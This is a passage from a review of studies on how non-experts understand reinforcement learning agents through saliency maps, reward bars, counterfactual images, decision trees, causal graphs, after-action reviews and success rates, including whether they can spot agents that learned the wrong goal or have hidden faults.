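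The researchers tested the maps on agents that they knew had learned the wrong thing. One agent learned to play while dots at the top of the screen showed the move a skilled agent would make. A control agent learned with random dots. Both scored at least as well as people do, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

They then showed 31 students both agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The students watched first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 21 students said the other agent relied mainly on the ball, and afterwards 21 said it relied mainly on the dots.

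So the maps gave people the right idea, which most had missed before. But no comparison group watched twice without maps, and the dots were unusually easy to spot because they had no other role in the game. The CoinRun agent would be a harder case. In an ordinary level the coin lies next to the wall, so a bright patch there could mean that either the coin or the wall matters. If someone moves the coin and the agent ignores it, the map will be dark around the coin, and users would have to notice the absence of a bright patch.

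Later results were weaker. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (first published in 2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the ordinary score, one only from eating power pills, and one from the score with a large penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw clips, with or without the maps, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for varied high-stakes moments. They described each agent's strategy, selected the objects that mattered most to it and chose the better of two agents.

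People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better at selecting the objects. The maps did not significantly change any of the results, although people who saw them with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips tended to write somewhat better descriptions. Most participants did not mention the maps when justifying their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another did not know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

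A saliency map shows which parts of the picture matter to the agent, but not what it is trying to achieve. The maps helped people see that the agents relied on Pac-Man's position, while the clips were more useful for identifying goals such as eating power pills. In an earlier, easier test, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants were able to match maps of important objects to the corresponding scenes from the game. They could do that by comparing positions on the screen, without understanding the agent.

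### Stories that nobody tests

People can easily infer more from a saliency map than it shows, for example that an agent has learned to aim at gaps in the Breakout wall because a gap lights up. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. Researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour in 40 cases, and they backed up only three of the 46 claims with further experimental evidence. Laypeople are unlikely to be more careful than these specialists.

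Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories on agents of their own, by changing the game itself instead of blurring the picture.

- *The agent aims at gaps in the wall.* If so, the bright area should have moved with the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the gap became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right.
- *The agent uses the score to find its way.* In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score on the screen was often as bright as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse, by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed.
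- *The agent watches nearby enemies.* The researchers had the impression that enemies lit up as they came closer. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for coming up with ideas about an agent but cannot confirm them. They recommended stating each idea so that an experiment could disprove it, by specifying which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and how that makes it behave.

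The experiments cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the maps than on the maps themselves. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, which few people would have suspected, but it did not show how. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured whether the bright area followed the gap in the wall, not whether the agent hit the ball there. An agent that had learned to aim at gaps in only one part of the wall could have produced the same maps.

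Greydanus and colleagues had already used maps in the way Atrey and colleagues recommend. Their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents did not seem to respond to ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. A layperson could follow up an idea in this way only if she could inspect the reward or move the ghosts in a test run.

### Splitting the expected reward by type

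In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each type of reward. If Q_c(s, a) is the reward of type c that it expects after taking action a in state s, its overall estimate is

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

and it takes the action with the highest total. The user sees the separate estimates as bars. In this invented example, Ms. Pac-Man can go left or up. Filled squares are expected gains and empty ones are expected losses.

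| Type of reward | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | ■■■■■■ 6 | ■■■ 3 |
| Power pills | 0 | ■ 1 |
| Blue ghosts | 0 | ■■■■■■ 6 |
| Dying | □ −1 | □□□ −3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The agent goes up for the chance to eat the blue ghosts, although it expects fewer dots there and a greater risk of dying. Without the blue ghosts, up would be worth only 1, while left would still be worth 5. A replay would show the move but not the reasons for it.

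Designers have to build the split into training and cannot add it to a finished agent. They also choose and name the reward types, which is a serious limitation when an agent has learned the wrong goal. CoinRun has one type of reward, so its chart would have a single bar, labelled "coin". An agent that had learned only to run right would still have collected a coin at the end of every successful training run, so it would predict that reward. The bar would therefore be tall, which would seem to confirm that the agent's goal was the coin.

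Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the reward bars with 127 people who judged simulated cars and 159 who judged Ms. Pac-Man agents. Participants saw either high-stakes moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS or moments sampled at random. Half the groups saw these as videos, and the others saw still images with the bars. All participants then said which of two rewards each agent prioritised, or whether it had no preference.

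The bars made people more accurate in both games (p < 0.02 for the cars and p < 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). The HIGHLIGHTS moments improved overall accuracy only for Ms. Pac-Man, and only without the bars. These moments may also have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS moments, 44% with bars and random moments, and 18% to 26% with videos alone.

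Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well, since people had to compare rewards and the bars display them. For the Ms. Pac-Man agents, the researchers had used the same kind of estimates, along with the agents' actions, to determine the correct answers. The study therefore shows that laypeople can read the bars, but not that the bars would help them discover a goal that designers had not listed. Despite the gain in accuracy, people with bars were no more confident or satisfied than people who watched the HIGHLIGHTS videos.

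### Using both in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game built for the study. Each turn, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. None of the 124 participants had studied computer science as their main subject or taken an AI course.

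At 14 points in the game, each participant predicted the agent's next attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. The software made the saliency maps by changing the properties of objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy, instead of blurring them. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

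Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars wrote better descriptions than people who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars also showed, as a replay could not, that the agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. It had sometimes attacked at random in training, and its estimates still included the losses from hitting friends by accident, although the finished agent seemed to attack a friend only when it had no alternative. Only eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. An explanation can therefore reveal a quirk that a replay doesn't show, but most people who see the explanation may still miss it.

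Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group improved with practice, and the most helpful explanation varied from one situation to the next. In three of the 14 situations, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Those with both seem to have had too much to take in. Their extra time was more than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars added together, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One control participant correctly predicted an attack by reasoning that the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen and got it wrong.

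### The smallest change that alters the action

Contrastive highlights show an agent's action beside its second choice in the same situation. A counterfactual image instead shows the situation changed as little as possible to make the agent act differently. For example, Ms. Pac-Man might take a long route to a power pill to avoid a ghost, or because the agent hasn't learned the shorter route. If removing the ghost from the picture makes the agent take the shorter route, the ghost was probably the reason.

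*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) produced such images with a pair of neural networks. The program first sorts frames from the agent's games by the action the agent took. One network then learns to change a frame from one group, such as "left", into one that fits another, such as "right". The other network learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to classify each frame by group. The first network has to produce frames that look real and appear to belong to the intended group. It must also be able to turn them back into the originals, which discourages needless changes.

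The researchers could check the images by feeding them to the agent. For three Ms. Pac-Man agents, between 46% and 59% of the images led to the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an earlier method. A user who trusts such an image may therefore be learning about a change that would not have altered the agent's action.

The study compared 30 people who saw no counterfactual images, 28 who saw images from the earlier method and 23 who saw images from the new one. All of them saw five important moments for each agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. The groups averaged 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3, respectively. People who saw the new method's images scored significantly higher than those who saw no images (p = 0.001) and those who saw the earlier method's images (p = 0.038).

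Two details weaken this result. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who were meant to see the new images and nobody from the group without images. One ground for exclusion was never looking at the images, so the people left in that group may have made more effort than those in the group without images. The earlier method also seems to have helped, even though most of its images were wrong about the agent's action. People may have picked the right object because something visibly happened to it, without learning what the agent would do.

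Although the three groups differed in how well they understood the agents' strategies, they did about equally well when the researchers asked which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. To answer, people also had to know how the game rewards each strategy. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps but scored 944 points, while the one that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone who recognises that an agent plays safe may still wrongly assume that it will score well.

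The new images did not make people more satisfied either. The researchers had predicted higher ratings with the new images than with no images, but the ratings tended to be lower (one-sided p = 0.996). Some participants complained about smudges and other visual errors in the images.

### Rules and causal graphs

Users may prefer to ask the agent questions. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, which displays answers to three kinds of question about an agent's actions. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on features of the situation, to copy the agent's policy. In the three tasks they used, the tree chose the same action as the agent at least 99% of the time.

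- *Why did it do this?* The system follows the tree's tests for the current situation and displays the conditions that led to the action.
- *Why not that?* It finds the most similar situation in which the agent would have taken the other action, and displays the conditions for both.
- *When does it do this?* It displays the three sets of conditions that cover the most situations in which the agent takes the action.

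In one example, a robot that can carry two boxes picks up one and passes the second. A user who asks when the robot picks up boxes learns that it does so only when carrying nothing. She could have guessed this from a few replays, but the rule covers every situation in the task.

The tree can only tell features apart if they vary separately in the situations it learned from. If it learned from ordinary CoinRun levels, it could copy the agent's actions perfectly using a rule about the coin that the agent does not follow. The user would then read a clear rule that looks accurate but gives the wrong cause for the agent's behaviour.

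Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, compared PolicyExplainer with a system that gave its answers in text. They found PolicyExplainer's answers easier to understand, and all ten preferred them. Three HIV researchers who tried it on an agent that recommended drugs also liked it. But participants decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and the study did not test whether they had.

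A more recent tool explains a whole strategy with a causal graph, in which arrows show what influences what. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, used it for an agent that plays MicroRTS, a small war game between a blue and a red army. Experts first choose the quantities to track, such as the number of each kind of unit. For every pair of quantities, a statistical model f estimates how the next change in one depends on the other, with the remaining quantities x held fixed. The estimated effect is

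τ(x) = f(1, x) − f(0, x),

where 1 and 0 stand for a higher and a lower value of the first quantity. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of these estimates fall on the same side of zero. An arrow represents a real cause only if the experts have not left out something that affects both quantities.

Eight people with long experience of strategy games tried the tool, so the results may not apply to novices. They rated the graphs for particular moments 4.6 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability. In a small prediction test, they got all eight answers right with these graphs and four out of eight without them. This result is encouraging, but one published question asked which blue units would be affected first if the enemy built more of a certain unit, which is close to asking people to read the graph's arrows. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

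High ratings for a graph do not show that it is accurate. One expert was puzzled by two arrows suggesting that more of one kind of blue unit meant fewer of another, and vice versa. After the experimenter explained this relationship, the expert accepted it as a trade-off in the agent's strategy. But when the researchers made the test for their overall graph stricter, from a 95% threshold to 99%, both arrows between those two kinds of unit disappeared.

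### Picking the goal from an explanation

The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues tested explanations on a harder task. Participants had to identify whether a Ms. Pac-Man agent was trying to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or die quickly. Each question showed a moment from the game and one explanation of the agent's decision at that moment. The 100 participants each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

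| Explanation | What it showed | Right goal | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence saying what it would do next | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The parts of the picture that most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

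Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The clips were the best or close to the best explanation for all four goals, but people who saw them still often chose the wrong goal. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose energy pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41). When it was trying to lose a life, only 45 chose correctly, while 28 chose energy pills and ghosts and 21 thought it was trying to survive. People overlooked this goal even though it was on the list, because it made no sense to them as players.

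Most of the forecast's advantage over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people identified about half the time. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. When shown the sentence about the next action, people identified the agent trying to survive 46.5% of the time. This may be because they chose "survive" unusually often whatever the agent's goal was.

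With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. It was energy pills and ghosts when the goal was dots or survival, survival when the goal was energy pills and ghosts, and eating dots when the goal was losing a life. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently draw the wrong conclusion because the parts of the picture that matter for a given goal differ between people and neural networks. That may be right, but if everyone had simply guessed, there would still have been about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of the right answer never coming top. The best evidence for a misreading is that 37 people thought the agent that was trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots, though some may just have favoured that answer.

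After each answer, participants said how confident they were. The table shows the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, so "31% of 32" means that participants gave 32 answers at that level and 31% were correct.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 80% of 5 | 31% of 32 | 49% of 92 | 56% of 213 | 60% of 58 |
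| Reward forecast | 56% of 16 | 31% of 72 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 149 | 35% of 31 |
| Next action | 56% of 9 | 29% of 42 | 29% of 129 | 30% of 172 | 21% of 48 |
| Saliency map | 21% of 14 | 17% of 83 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 143 | 24% of 45 |

When people saw clips, their confidence was a reasonable guide to whether they were right, apart from five very unconfident answers. It was almost useless with the other three explanations. Across those three, people were right in 29% of the answers they felt confident or very confident about, and 28% of those they felt unconfident or very unconfident about. Words such as "confident" do not stand for exact percentages, so calibration cannot be measured precisely. But people who said they were very confident after reading the agent's next action were right only 21% of the time, which is poor calibration under any reasonable interpretation of "very confident".

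Participants' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to which ones helped. They felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the clips, but they were correct about half as often with it. The reward forecast produced the second-best results, but a company that chose explanations by asking users which they understood would reject it first, because participants rated it lowest for understanding.

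Towers and colleagues list several limitations of their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and better instructions might have raised the scores. Participants answered only four questions per explanation, so a single mistake had a large effect on the score. The survey tested comprehension at the start but did not check attention later. The agents also sometimes made moves that did not serve their goals, which could have misled even careful participants.

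The study also had no group that watched an ordinary replay, so it cannot show whether adding an explanation to a replay helps. The only explanation that worked well was itself a recording of the agent playing.

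## What users conclude about why an agent succeeded or failed

When a warehouse robot drives into a crate, its operator needs to know why before deciding what to do next. She might use brighter crates, move the shelves further apart or give the robot more training.

### What makes a causal conclusion correct

A user's causal conclusion is correct if changing the factor it names, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome. For example, a user who concludes that a robot hit a crate because the crate was the same grey as the floor is right if the robot would have avoided a bright crate in the same place. The user can't tell this from a recording, which shows only the run with the grey crate.

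"It was in a hurry" is a plausible story because it fits the video, but nobody can check it until someone says what change would have prevented the crash. "It is bad at avoiding obstacles" is a judgement of skill, and may be true whatever caused this crash. People can judge skill well without knowing any causes. For example, users who taught a racing car noticed that it drove better, but apparently could not tell what would carry over to new tracks.

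In software engineering, a failure is incorrect behaviour that people can see, and a fault is its underlying cause. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) applies both terms to agents. An agent's failure is a decision that the user finds inadequate, and the fault is the mistaken reasoning behind it. An agent with a fault can still succeed by luck.

Suppose the crate stood on a yellow line that runs along the floor to the shelves, with a narrow gap beside it. At least three causes could produce much the same video:

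- The robot did not detect the crate, because it is as grey as the floor.
- The robot detected the crate but misjudged the gap, and thought it had room to pass.
- The robot was pursuing another goal. In training the line was always clear and always led to the right shelf, so the robot learned to follow the line.

Running the same scene again would show only whether the robot hits the crate every time. To find the cause, the operator has to change one thing and leave the rest alone. The table shows what she would see in each case.

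| Change for the next run | Did not detect the crate | Misjudged the gap | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the crate in bright tape | Avoids it | Hits it | Hits it |
| Move the shelves back to widen the gap | Hits it | Gets past | Hits it |
| Repaint the line so that it curves round the crate | Hits it | Hits it | Avoids it |

In real cases, an agent can have more than one fault. A robot that overlooks grey crates and also misjudges gaps would hit the crate in all three runs, and the operator would have to make two changes at once to discover both faults. A crash may also have several correct explanations. The robot would not have crashed if nobody had left a crate in the aisle, so "someone left a crate there" is also correct, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to improve the robot.

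Successes have causes in the same sense. The robot arm sank onto the workbench and happened to land on the right object. It succeeded because of where the object was, and would have failed if someone had moved the object.

### A flaw that the videos hid

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could find the fault in an agent that seemed to play normally. The researchers trained two agents on Space Invaders, a game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at aliens and shelters behind barriers. They masked part of one agent's picture so that it could not see its own ship. The two agents had almost the same average score.

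The researchers tried several flaws before they found one that didn't show in the agent's behaviour. An agent that saw only half of the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Making an agent unable to see the barriers had no effect, because it learned where they were.

The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play a full round. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor, and asked which agent it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Participants then studied ten moments from each agent's game. For each moment, they saw the original picture and a changed version in which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. They then saw a chart of what they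 had thought each agent paid attention to, and answered the original questions again.

Half of the participants saw pictures that a neural network had made by altering the original as little as possible. The other half saw the closest real frames the software could find among 25 million.

| | Generated pictures (30 people) | Real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent after the videos | 17 | 19 |
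| Picked the flawed agent after the pictures | 27 | 14 |
| Named the flaw after the videos | 0 | 0 |
| Named the flaw after the pictures | 18 | 5 |

Participants who watched the videos did little better than chance at identifying which agent had the flaw. None of the 60 named the flaw, although random guessing would have led about seven of them to pick both the right agent and the right flaw, so they probably had the wrong idea about the cause. One participant noticed more damage on the ship's side of the barriers and concluded, plausibly but wrongly, that the agent could not see the barriers.

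The generated pictures helped reveal the flaw because the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's pictures. That agent could not respond to the ship's position, whereas a small change in position could lead the normal agent to a different action. The real frames were faithful to the game, but they differed from the originals in many ways at once, sometimes including the ship's position. This hid the flaw because people could not tell which differences mattered. Students looking for the highway car's trigger had the same difficulty when they could not vary one condition at a time.

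The fall from 19 to 14 in the group with real frames could be due to chance. But all participants in both groups said the explanations were useful, so we can't tell from their opinions whether the explanations had worked.

The task was easier than finding a fault in ordinary use. People knew that one agent was faulty and that the fault was a kind of blindness, and they had four options to choose from. The researchers had also adjusted the picture generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see.

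### A routine for reviewing decisions

An explanation leaves people to work out for themselves how to use it. The US Army developed after-action reviews to help teams go over a training exercise together, and hospitals and emergency services now use them too. Khanna and colleagues adapted the method for AI agents as After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. In their experiment, it worked as follows:

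1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and what the agent is supposed to achieve.
2. The replay pauses, and the participant predicts the agent's next decision.
3. She watches the decision, then writes down what the agent did, why she thinks it did so and what she would change.
4. She goes through an explanation of the decision, taking its rows in any order but finishing each one before she starts another. She marks anything that looks wrong and answers the same questions about it. She can also give each problem a label.
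5. She repeats this for the next decision.

The 65 participants all had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, and none had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a simplified version of the war game StarCraft II. The explanation was a diagram showing moves the agent had considered, the situations it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning from each.

Thirty-three participants were given the full routine. The other 32 saw the same replay and diagram, predicted the agent's moves and described what it did. But nobody asked them why it did so or what they would change, and they could move between rows of the diagram without finishing any.

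The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain kind in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round. In another, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99% after one move and at 0.1% after an almost identical move. The faults had arisen naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests almost never found them.

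| Average per participant | Full routine | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the ten faults | 23% | 8% |
| Score for accuracy of the reports | 18% | 12% |

People who followed the routine reported more problems, and their reports were more accurate (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Based on the scores in the table, they found about three times as much.

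Both groups predicted the next move, so that cannot explain the difference. The "why" questions may have helped, but so may the labels, the need to finish each row or the extra time people spent following the routine. People who labelled problems with ideas from the game or from AI, such as "bad prediction", tended to find more faults than people who only numbered them, but the first group may have understood the diagram better to begin with.

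Even with the routine, people missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and most of their reports matched none of them. The two-hour sessions were apparently too short, and the researchers had told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

Participants could find the faults by checking the diagram against the rules of the game. They did not have to show that the agent would have chosen another move, or won, without the fault. AAR/AI helped people find mistakes in the agent's reasoning, but someone would still have to correct a mistake and run the agent again to learn whether it had caused the defeat.

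### Showing the situation the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked people to name the cause of a failure when the researchers knew what it was. Their method is for agents that learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action:

Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

the probability of each next state s_{t+1}, given the current state s_t and action a_t. The researchers added a second model that works backwards:

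Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

Suppose a robot walks past a stove that the user expected it to use. The forward model predicts what would have happened if the robot had used the stove. From that result, the reverse model generates a picture of how the kitchen should have looked beforehand for the robot to choose that action. The user compares this picture with the real kitchen.

A simulated robot had to make coffee in a small world like Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that people could not guess the answer from common sense. To make the robot brittle, the researchers trained it in a world that never changed. They then removed, moved or blocked one object. Seventy people recruited online watched the robot fail in four such scenarios. Everyone saw a video and four still pictures. For 37 participants, each still came with a generated picture of what the robot had expected.

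Participants picked one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so they had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the cause.

| What the researchers did | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
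| All four | 65% | 27% |

The results supported all four of the researchers' hypotheses. People with the generated pictures identified causes more accurately, were more satisfied, reported more trust and found the task less demanding. They took about as long as people without the pictures.

Without the pictures, only one person in 33 realised that the robot had failed because an unnecessary object was missing. Its absence would not confuse a person making coffee, so viewers had little reason to suspect it. But the robot had always seen that object in training and had come to depend on it. People most need help finding this kind of cause, and even with the pictures about three-quarters missed it.

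The answers were causes in the strict sense, because the researchers had changed one thing in a world where the robot used to succeed. But participants could find the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures, without understanding the robot's policy or predicting what it would do if something else changed. Singh and colleagues hope that users could also learn to correct such a robot by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

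The rise in trust is hard to interpret because participants may have been rating either the explanations or the robot. More trust in the explanations may be justified, but the robot failed in every scenario participants saw.

### Two videos and a chat window

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for reviewing a session with an AI agent. A person and the agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. The person can then replay the session from both points of view, in two videos synchronized on one timeline, with markers where the agent made a decision. A chat window beside the videos connects to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

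If the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had plenty, she could pause the video and ask what stage of its plan the agent had reached. GPT-4 answers from a description of the task, a log of events and the time at which she paused, without seeing the video. A newer language model might reason better about the log, but it could not recover a cause that nobody had recorded. In this example, people had written the agent's rules as a decision tree, and the log records which branch it took. The log of an agent that learned its policy may have no such entry.

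Nobody has yet reported a test of whether the tool helps people, but Gu and colleagues propose one. Pairs would play three rounds, with or without using the tool between rounds. The researchers would disrupt the agent's perception, decisions or movements and see whether people could work out why it was behaving oddly, which would directly test their conclusions about causes. Gu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not always accurate, so the test would also need to check whether the tool's answers are accurate.

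Military debriefs classify human errors as failures of perception, decision-making or execution. These categories cover a robot that overlooks a crate or misjudges a gap, but they fit the robot that follows the yellow line less well. That robot may see the crate, choose sensibly for its own goal and steer perfectly. Members of a human team usually share a goal, so their debriefs need a separate category for pursuing the wrong goal less.

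### What people infer without help

Most people who watch an agent have no generated pictures or facilitator. Hilpert and colleagues give the fullest account of what viewers come up with unaided, in their interviews about the frozen lake and their larger experiment with the cleaning and medication robots.

In both experiments, people's accounts covered the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. The larger experiment asked about all four explicitly, but they had first come up in the more open interviews. The accounts also changed as the robots improved. Early on, some people thought a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but such comments had almost disappeared by the last videos.

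Hilpert and colleagues did not score the explanations for accuracy, but some can be checked against how the agents worked. The cleaning robot learned by keeping a table of numbers, one for each action in each square of the room, and adjusting them after each move. One viewer thought it had "split the room into four quadrants" to learn where the obstacles were. The robot's path may well have given that impression, so this is another plausible explanation, but nothing in the table corresponds to quadrants.

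In the interviews, people who watched the learning process in six short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in two long videos. A tool that splits a replay into short pieces may therefore help people think of more possible causes, though not necessarily better ones.

People may also ask few questions about causes. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues gave ten pairs of experienced players a 16-minute replay and told them that one of the competitors was an AI with some flaws. The pairs could pause, rewind and look around the map. Of the 202 questions they asked each other, 148 were about what was happening, and only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something.

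About half of these "why" questions followed something unexpected. Five of the ten pairs asked no "why" questions, and people in two of those pairs remarked that the play looked standard. When an agent's success looks normal, people have little reason to ask why it succeeded, even if it succeeded for the wrong reason, as the CoinRun agent does on an ordinary level.

Participants also had difficulty keeping up with the game. They overlooked both new buildings and cancelled orders, so they could not consider them as causes of the outcome. One complained that too much was happening at once. The pairs who rewound most took more than three times as long as the game itself.

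### What people make of success rates

Buyers of a household robot may know how often it succeeds without having seen it work. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates and Beyond*, studied what people conclude from these success rates. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose model that can control a robot in many tasks, such as putting soup in the fridge on request.

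The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 kitchen tasks from published tests of robots. Before each task, participants might see the robot's estimate of its success rate, a description of how it expected to fail, its success rate on a similar task, a description of a failure on that task, or any combination of these. The "estimates" were real test results. Participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The software picked the video at random, with the probability of showing a success equal to the real success rate.

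Each kind of information made people feel better able to judge the robot. High success rates made them more comfortable with the idea of having it at home, while descriptions of failures did not. But only the robot's estimate for the task itself made their predictions significantly more accurate. Given that estimate, they were right 61.9% of the time.

That is not as good as it sounds. The researchers published the success rates and the pairs of similar tasks, so readers can work out how well some simple rules would have done.

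| How to predict the outcome | Expected to be right |
|---|---|
| Always predict success | 66% |
| Predict success if the robot's estimate is above 50% | 76% |
| Predict success if the rate on the similar task is above 50% | 49% |
| Participants who saw the robot's estimate | 62% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because nobody asked them for a yes-or-no prediction. Sheidlower and colleagues counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predicting success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure.

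In the final survey, 84% of people called the success rate on a similar task useful, the highest share for any of the four kinds of information. But the robot that put away soup in 80% of its attempts put away a bottle of tea in only 20%. Three members of the laboratory had matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to require, and anyone who relied on these matches would have been misled. Tasks that look alike to a person may be very different for a robot, and a success rate doesn't show what makes a task hard.

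The failure descriptions did not give causes either, because the researchers deliberately described only what happened, for instance that the robot grasped the can and then stopped. When asked what else they would like to know, many participants wanted to learn how the robot coped with changes in its surroundings or task. This is close to asking what causes its failures, because the answer would tell them which changes affect whether it succeeds.

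The people most confident that the robot would succeed had seen an average estimated chance of success of about 76%, so they should have expected it to fail roughly one time in four. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as a possible sign of poor calibration.

They also asked 14 people in a university lobby about a real robot stacking soup cans on a shelf. The robot ran a policy trained only for that task, not a foundation model. Most of these people also found all four kinds of information useful, but they thought more about the consequences of a failure, such as a can landing on a tiled kitchen floor. The researchers did not test the participants' predictions.

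### Do people read human motives into agents?

Some people seem to believe that an agent cares about safety. Hilpert and colleagues' interviewee thought this of the frozen-lake agent, though the wording of the question may have encouraged it. The larger experiment used more neutral questions, but one participant still thought the medication robot's goals included placing the box safely for the patient. The robot's reward counted only the distance to the target and the delivery, though the participant may just have meant that the robot was trying not to drop the box.

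Such remarks show that the error happens, but not how common it is. Saying that a robot "wants" something can also be a convenient way to describe its behaviour. It becomes a mistake when it leads to a wrong prediction, such as that the robot will slow down near a person. Neither experiment tested whether it did. People often failed to recognise the Ms. Pac-Man agent that was trying to lose a life, which may be such a mistake, but they may also have misread the clips.

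Participants in Penney and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake. They watched a replay of a professional human player but were told the player was an AI, and they generally believed it. One explained the player's habits by saying that "he must have been programmed to spam". Another wondered, when the play looked human, whether the AI was trying to act like a person. Their explanations depended on what they had heard about the player as well as on what they saw.

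Seeing an agent's expected rewards can also lead people to describe it in more mechanical terms. In the strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, 46 participants described the agent as trying to maximise its score, and 36 of them were in the two groups that had seen its expected rewards as bars. This describes more accurately how the agent chose its moves, but it did not help those groups predict those moves reliably.

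### Do people judge a decision by how it turned out?

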